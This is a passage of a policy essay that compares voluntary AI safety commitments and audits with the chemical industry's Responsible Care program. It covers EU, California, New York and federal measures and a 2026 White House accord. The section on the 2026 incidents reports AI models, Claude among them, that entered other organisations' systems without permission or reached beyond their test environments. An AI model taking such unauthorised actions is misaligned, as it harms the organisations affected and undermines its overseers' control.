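King and Lenox's data covered about 1,500 chemical firms, while only 20 companies signed the Seoul commitments. In the earlier ten-firm example, each firm shirked because an effort that cost it 3 was worth only 2 to it. With five firms, each firm's effort would reduce the chance of a law by twice as much and be worth 4, so each would make the effort. Shirking should therefore be less likely in a smaller group, unless the effort also costs each firm more, and delaying a leading AI model by a month could be very expensive.

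Outsiders can't measure the harm AI companies cause as well as they could measure chemical companies' pollution, which makes shirking more likely. AI has no counterpart to the Toxics Release Inventory, which covered plants whether or not their owners had joined a voluntary program. Anyone can test an AI model once a company sells access to it. But outsiders can't see how well the company guards the weights, which tests it skipped, or what its unreleased models do inside the company.

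A 2025 California law, SB 53, will provide some of the missing information by requiring certain developers to report critical safety incidents. But incidents are harder to compare than pounds of solvent, because a developer that monitors its models closely will find more of them than a careless one, just as Responsible Care members may have looked dirty because they reported more fully. Serious incidents are also rare, which was a major problem in the studies of chemical accidents.

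Competition also makes shirking more likely, especially on promises that take time to keep. A chemical company that spent more than its rivals on detecting leaks lost some profit but probably kept its customers. An AI developer that delays a model may lose customers to whichever company releases first, and some developers have made their promises to stop conditional on what competitors do.

A powerful supplier could instead press its customers to comply, as large chemical manufacturers did when they made distributors accept audits. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has similar power over its customers. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Nvidia will require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips. But Nvidia was responding to political pressure over exports to China, so this is little reason to expect it to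 police safety testing unprompted.

Antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another in both AI and chemicals. AI developers may be more constrained than chemical companies, because a court could see an agreement to pause or slow down as competitors restricting output. They can probably share test methods, but punishing a company that ignored the test results would be legally risky, which makes shirking more likely.

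The threat of AI legislation has changed repeatedly. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge such laws. In November 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

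A credible threat of legislation discourages shirking only if good behaviour makes the legislation less likely. The leading bills in Congress would apply no matter how well companies kept their promises. A developer that expects one of them to pass has some reason to prepare early, but it can't avoid the law by being careful.

### Shared blame for the 2026 incidents

Several AI developers had similar failures in 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* says Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. These cases offer a rough test of whether AI developers share a reputation.

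One firm's failure can hurt the others even if nobody thinks worse of them, because governments often apply one rule to a whole industry. Barnett and King give the example of the US Superfund program. The government couldn't tell which companies had filled the country's toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a fee to clean them up. They also cite research showing that electric utilities as a group lost market value after Three Mile Island. The first chairman of the nuclear industry's inspectorate said of that period, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee."

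The political response in AI has also covered the whole industry. In September 2026, six companies signed an accord at the White House on keeping their models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. Infosecurity Magazine connects that wording to disclosures by three of the companies, but all six accepted it. Two bills in Congress, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would let courts hold developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents. As Crowell & Moring describes them, neither bill singles out the companies that had incidents in 2026.

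This looks like a reputation commons, but when three developers report similar failures within months, the technology itself may be the problem. Legislators who want rules for every developer could then be responding to a risk that every developer poses, rather than blaming careful companies for the failures of careless ones. A better test would measure whether an incident at one company also led customers, insurers or investors to turn away from rivals with different safeguards.

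Shared blame gives a developer a reason to press its rivals to be careful, but it also reduces the credit the developer gets for its own care, which encourages it to shirk. AI developers don't appear to have better ways of pressing their rivals than chemical companies had, so shared blame alone will probably not prevent shirking.

### What signing the EU code brings

The clearest case of lighter treatment is in the European Union. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to meet duties that the EU's AI Act imposes on every company offering general-purpose models there. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright and, for the most capable models only, safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign. xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code went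 beyond the Act.

In guidelines issued that month, the European Commission said it would focus its supervision of signatories on whether they follow the code, and that it might count their commitments in their favour when setting a fine. A company that declines the code has to show compliance another way, for instance by comparing its own measures with those in the code, and may receive more requests for information. The Commission also promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Its power to fine these companies under the Act began in August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

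Companies that decline the code have the same legal duties under the AI Act as those that sign it. Developers therefore have less to gain from free-riding than chemical firms did, because Responsible Care's codes applied only to members of the association.

It makes sense for a regulator to ask signatories fewer questions if they have already given it their safety documents and it reads them. But being less likely to investigate a company just because it signed would be a mistake, because the company might stop complying, like the firm in the earlier inspection example.

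The guidelines state what the Commission intended, which may differ from what it does. To learn whether it has been stricter with Meta than with signatories, researchers would have to compare the requests and fines each company received with how well each complied.

### No safe harbor in California

California considered giving developers much stronger protection. SB 813 began as a plan for private organisations to certify AI developers, who would then be harder to sue. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the April 2025 version offered certified developers an affirmative defense, a legal argument that can defeat a claim if the developer proves it. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the next version, under which courts would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

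The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), kept neither protection. It creates a state credential for auditors but does not require any company to hire one.

| Version of SB 813 | Effect on a lawsuit over harm caused by AI |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Certified developers have an affirmative defense |
| May 2025 | Courts presume that certified developers took reasonable care |
| Signed September 2026 | An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

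Under the final version, a court can still hold an audited developer fully liable, so it is not a safe harbor. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, but calls the exact meaning of the phrase unclear. The clause covers the fact that an audit took place but does not mention its result. A developer could tell a jury that it had hired an auditor, and the injured person would presumably respond with the auditor's findings.

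Removing the protection made the credential less attractive to developers. It probably also made adverse selection less likely, because developers that expected to be sued would have gained the most from the earlier versions.

The law addresses only some of the reasons an auditor might be lenient. Auditors with the state credential can't accept a fee that depends on the result, but the developer can still choose and pay them, as plants in Gujarat did before the experiment there. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register and meet independence standards. They may not seek a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft would have barred them from taking one for 12 months after the audit (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The legislature's summary of the final law mentions no protection from liability for audited companies.

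### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, using the term that Trump now prefers for AI. Each company committed to:

- controls that monitor its models during training and deployment
- an internal team to check that the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess them
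- an independent committee of its board to oversee the work and see that problems get fixed

The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding. Gold and Talcott (2026) noted the same day in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* that the accord raised questions about enforcement.

On paper, this is stricter than early Responsible Care, whose members assessed themselves. However, the accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies are to meet regularly and develop the standards themselves.

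The administration followed up in October by announcing a task force that would report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026) reported that the task force had adopted its charter by the middle of that month. On December 3 its members met the six signatories and set the first deadlines, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists.

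| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum standards for the controls, and "aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

The news site Semafor judged that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement" (quoted in Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). Deadlines help because they show which companies are late, as when several missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a framework. But a company could meet most of these deadlines by appointing a team, signing a contract and holding a meeting.

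As with Responsible Care's codes, none of the deadlines sets a level of performance. None requires publication of the auditors' findings either. If an auditor publicly reported that a control had failed and the company then fixed it, that would be much better evidence that the accord was working.

### Did the accord displace legislation?

The day after the signing, Duball wrote in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to self-regulation for major developers. That fairly described the president's policy. But Trump had already resisted calls for new AI safety rules, so the accord may be a result of his opposition to regulation, not a reason for it. According to the accord itself, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

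Congress kept working on legislation. That summer, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits, incident reports and continuing safety assessments. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Seven weeks after the accord, Trahan released an outline of a revised version. According to Lau and colleagues, the revision would expand incident reporting and add audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models. In the same month, members of both parties started a House caucus on AI safety.

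The accord therefore hasn't ended the push for a federal law but could have weakened it. Some legislators may have decided to wait to see whether the companies keep their word, and a president who wants to veto a bill can point to the accord as the alternative. The election makes any such effect hard to detect, because new majorities would have revived interest in regulation anyway.

The survey experiments by Malhotra and colleagues suggest that any effect on public opinion was modest, because industry-wide membership mattered most in those experiments and the accord falls well short of it. Its six signatories don't include Amazon, Microsoft or any Chinese developer, though probably few voters know which companies are missing.

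### Laws that make promises binding

Several states now require by law what used to be voluntary. Under SB 53, large developers in California must write, publish and follow a safety framework. They must also protect employees who report serious risks (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). Many of these companies had already promised in Seoul to publish a framework. The law's main addition is that the state can penalise a company up to $1 million per violation for not following its own framework.

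But the developer still writes the document, and a company that can be fined for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less and to use phrases such as "may consider". Lawyers for Canadian chemical companies had a similar worry about signing their association's statement of principles. This is an inference about how AI developers will respond, and comparing their frameworks from before and after the law would test it.

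The fine is also small for companies of this size. If a company could make an extra $50 million by skipping a promised test, even a guaranteed $1 million fine wouldn't deter it, although bad publicity or a lawsuit might.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also puts safety duties on frontier developers. Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly audits. Compulsory audits remove the problem of adverse selection because they cover companies that would never have volunteered. But they won't necessarily make models safer, since compulsory certification brought no detectable improvement at Responsible Care plants. Those auditors examined management systems, though, and auditors who test an AI developer's safeguards directly might find more.

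A federal law could block some of these state rules. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the state laws. Trahan's November outline would instead let more protective state laws stand. It leaves open who would decide which laws are more protective, a question raised in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

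Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected to a proposed three-year limit on state action, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

### The case for voluntary commitments, and against

The best argument for voluntary commitments is their speed. The accord's signatories are due to hire outside auditors about three months after signing. SB 813 took well over a year to pass and gave California until 2028 to decide which auditors qualify for its credential. Nine days after signing the bill, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an order that moved this deadline to May 2027, according to Mondaq. Even then, the companies will have had their auditors for months before the state publishes its criteria. The early start is valuable, but it means that each company chooses an auditor without a public standard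 for judging the choice.

Voluntary commitments also let companies try out practices that legislators wouldn't yet know how to write into law. In 2024 several people told Transformer that the White House commitments gave policymakers prototypes for policy. SB 53 supports this view, since it requires the kind of framework that companies had earlier promised in Seoul. Fiefia's proposal in Utah has similar provisions: published safety protocols, incident reports and protection for employees who disclose problems. He withdrew it earlier in 2026 but plans to bring it back.

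Critics reply that companies copy the visible parts of good practice and neglect the rest. Grant Fergusson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, told Transformer that developers had assembled the "trappings" of responsible AI without much follow-through. Chris Painter of METR said that "external assessments with teeth" would eventually be necessary. The history of Responsible Care supports both claims.

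An industry that accepts voluntary measures may also fight compulsory ones. BSA, a trade association for software companies, welcomed the amendments that removed a proposed state AI safety commission from SB 813 and confirmed that audits would be optional. It still called the remaining framework for auditors premature. This is ordinary lobbying and doesn't prove bad faith, but it means legislators can't count on the industry to help turn its promises into law.

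A promise can serve as a template for law only if legislators copy it before companies withdraw it. California did so with safety frameworks, which it made compulsory through SB 53 the year after the Seoul summit. Legislators have been slower to copy the promise to stop developing models that are too dangerous. Four leading developers had weakened that promise by mid-2026, and SB 53 doesn't require a company to stop. The closest replacement is the emergency power in the FRONTIER Act, which Congress had not passed by early December 2026.
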